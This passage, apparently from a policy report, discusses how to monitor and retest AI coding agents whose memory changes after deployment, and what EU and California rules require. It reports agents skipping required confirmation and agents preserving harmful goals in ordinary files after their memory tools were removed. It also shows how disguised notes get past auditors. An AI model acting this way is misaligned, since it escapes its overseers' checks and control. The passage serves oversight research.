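Even a good test describes the agent only as it was on the day of the snapshot. For models that learn by changing their weights, Oxford AIGI proposes a limit on how far a deployed system may drift from the version evaluators tested, an automatic retest if it exceeds that limit, and detailed logs of what it has learned. Oxford AIGI accepts that none of them is fully developed. An agent's notes are easier to copy and compare than weights, so memory may be a good place to start applying these ideas.

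A limit on how much behaviour has changed is more useful than a limit on how much text has changed, because one line about confirmation can affect behaviour more than a hundred pages about the build system. Each week, the company could give a copy of the coding agent 20 requests that require confirmation and investigate if it acts without confirmation on two or more.

If the agent normally skips 1%, this rule would raise a false alarm about once every 59 weeks. It would almost certainly catch a jump to 50% in the first week, but would catch a rise to 5% in only about 26% of weeks. This weekly check therefore can't replace the full comparison.

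An agent should get a full test immediately after a new model, wider permissions, a major memory consolidation, a move to a different kind of work, or an incident. After the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain.

A log should record each change to the store, the session that made it, and the older entries it drew on. Together, the log and daily snapshots make it much quicker to find the cause of a problem. If the agent asked for confirmation in week 0 but not in week 12, the company can test the middle snapshot, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and keep halving until it finds the day. Seven rounds are enough to search 84 days, provided the change persisted once it appeared.

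Deleting the responsible note doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Chen and colleagues point out that a single success proves an attack works, but proving recovery requires checking every relevant place where the influence could return. They recommend testing again after the agent has resumed learning. The coding agent would therefore be retested after it has worked and consolidated its memory for a while, in case a surviving summary recreates the deleted rule.

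### What a reset costs and leaves behind

A company can also wipe its agents' memory on a schedule, which limits how long a bad lesson can last but also discards useful experience. Suppose the gap in the worked example grows steadily to 12 points over four weeks and then declines slowly to 10. An agent reset every four weeks would average 6 points more than a fresh copy, compared with about 9 for an agent with no resets. The reset agent would also forget its past mistakes, including the retry limit that caused duplicate payments.

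Restoring an older snapshot discards less of the agent's memory than starting from nothing. If the harmful note appeared in week 9, the company could restore the week 8 snapshot and keep the lesson about Redis. But it needs a good log to know that the week 8 snapshot had no harmful notes.

Neither option removes what the agent has left elsewhere. When Das and colleagues took away the memory tools, agents wrote their harmful goals to ordinary files in 74% of first sessions. Thoroughly resetting the coding agent would require searching the company's files for such leftovers while keeping the three months of legitimate work stored in the same places.

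Checking notes before they enter the store would leave less to clean up later, but it isn't enough either. An auditor based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the spread of harmful goals from 71% to 34% of runs. It did much better with openly harmful notes than with notes that resembled ordinary policies or lessons, and the note about confirmation is of the second kind.

### What the law requires when a deployed system changes

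Under the EU's code of practice, signatories may have to update their safety report if a model's capabilities change materially, if people start using it differently, or if developments make earlier evaluations less valid. A measured gap larger than the safety margin would probably be reason for an update. Signatories must also generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, which gives them a regular opportunity to test agents with older memory stores.

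California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also explain in a published framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so an agent's accumulated notes would not obviously count as a modification. But if an agent with a long history caused a critical safety incident, the developer would normally have to report it to the state within 15 days.

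The code and SB 53 both apply to the companies that develop models. The company that uses the coding agent holds the agent's notes and may be the only one able to take a snapshot, but neither set of rules requires that company to test anything.
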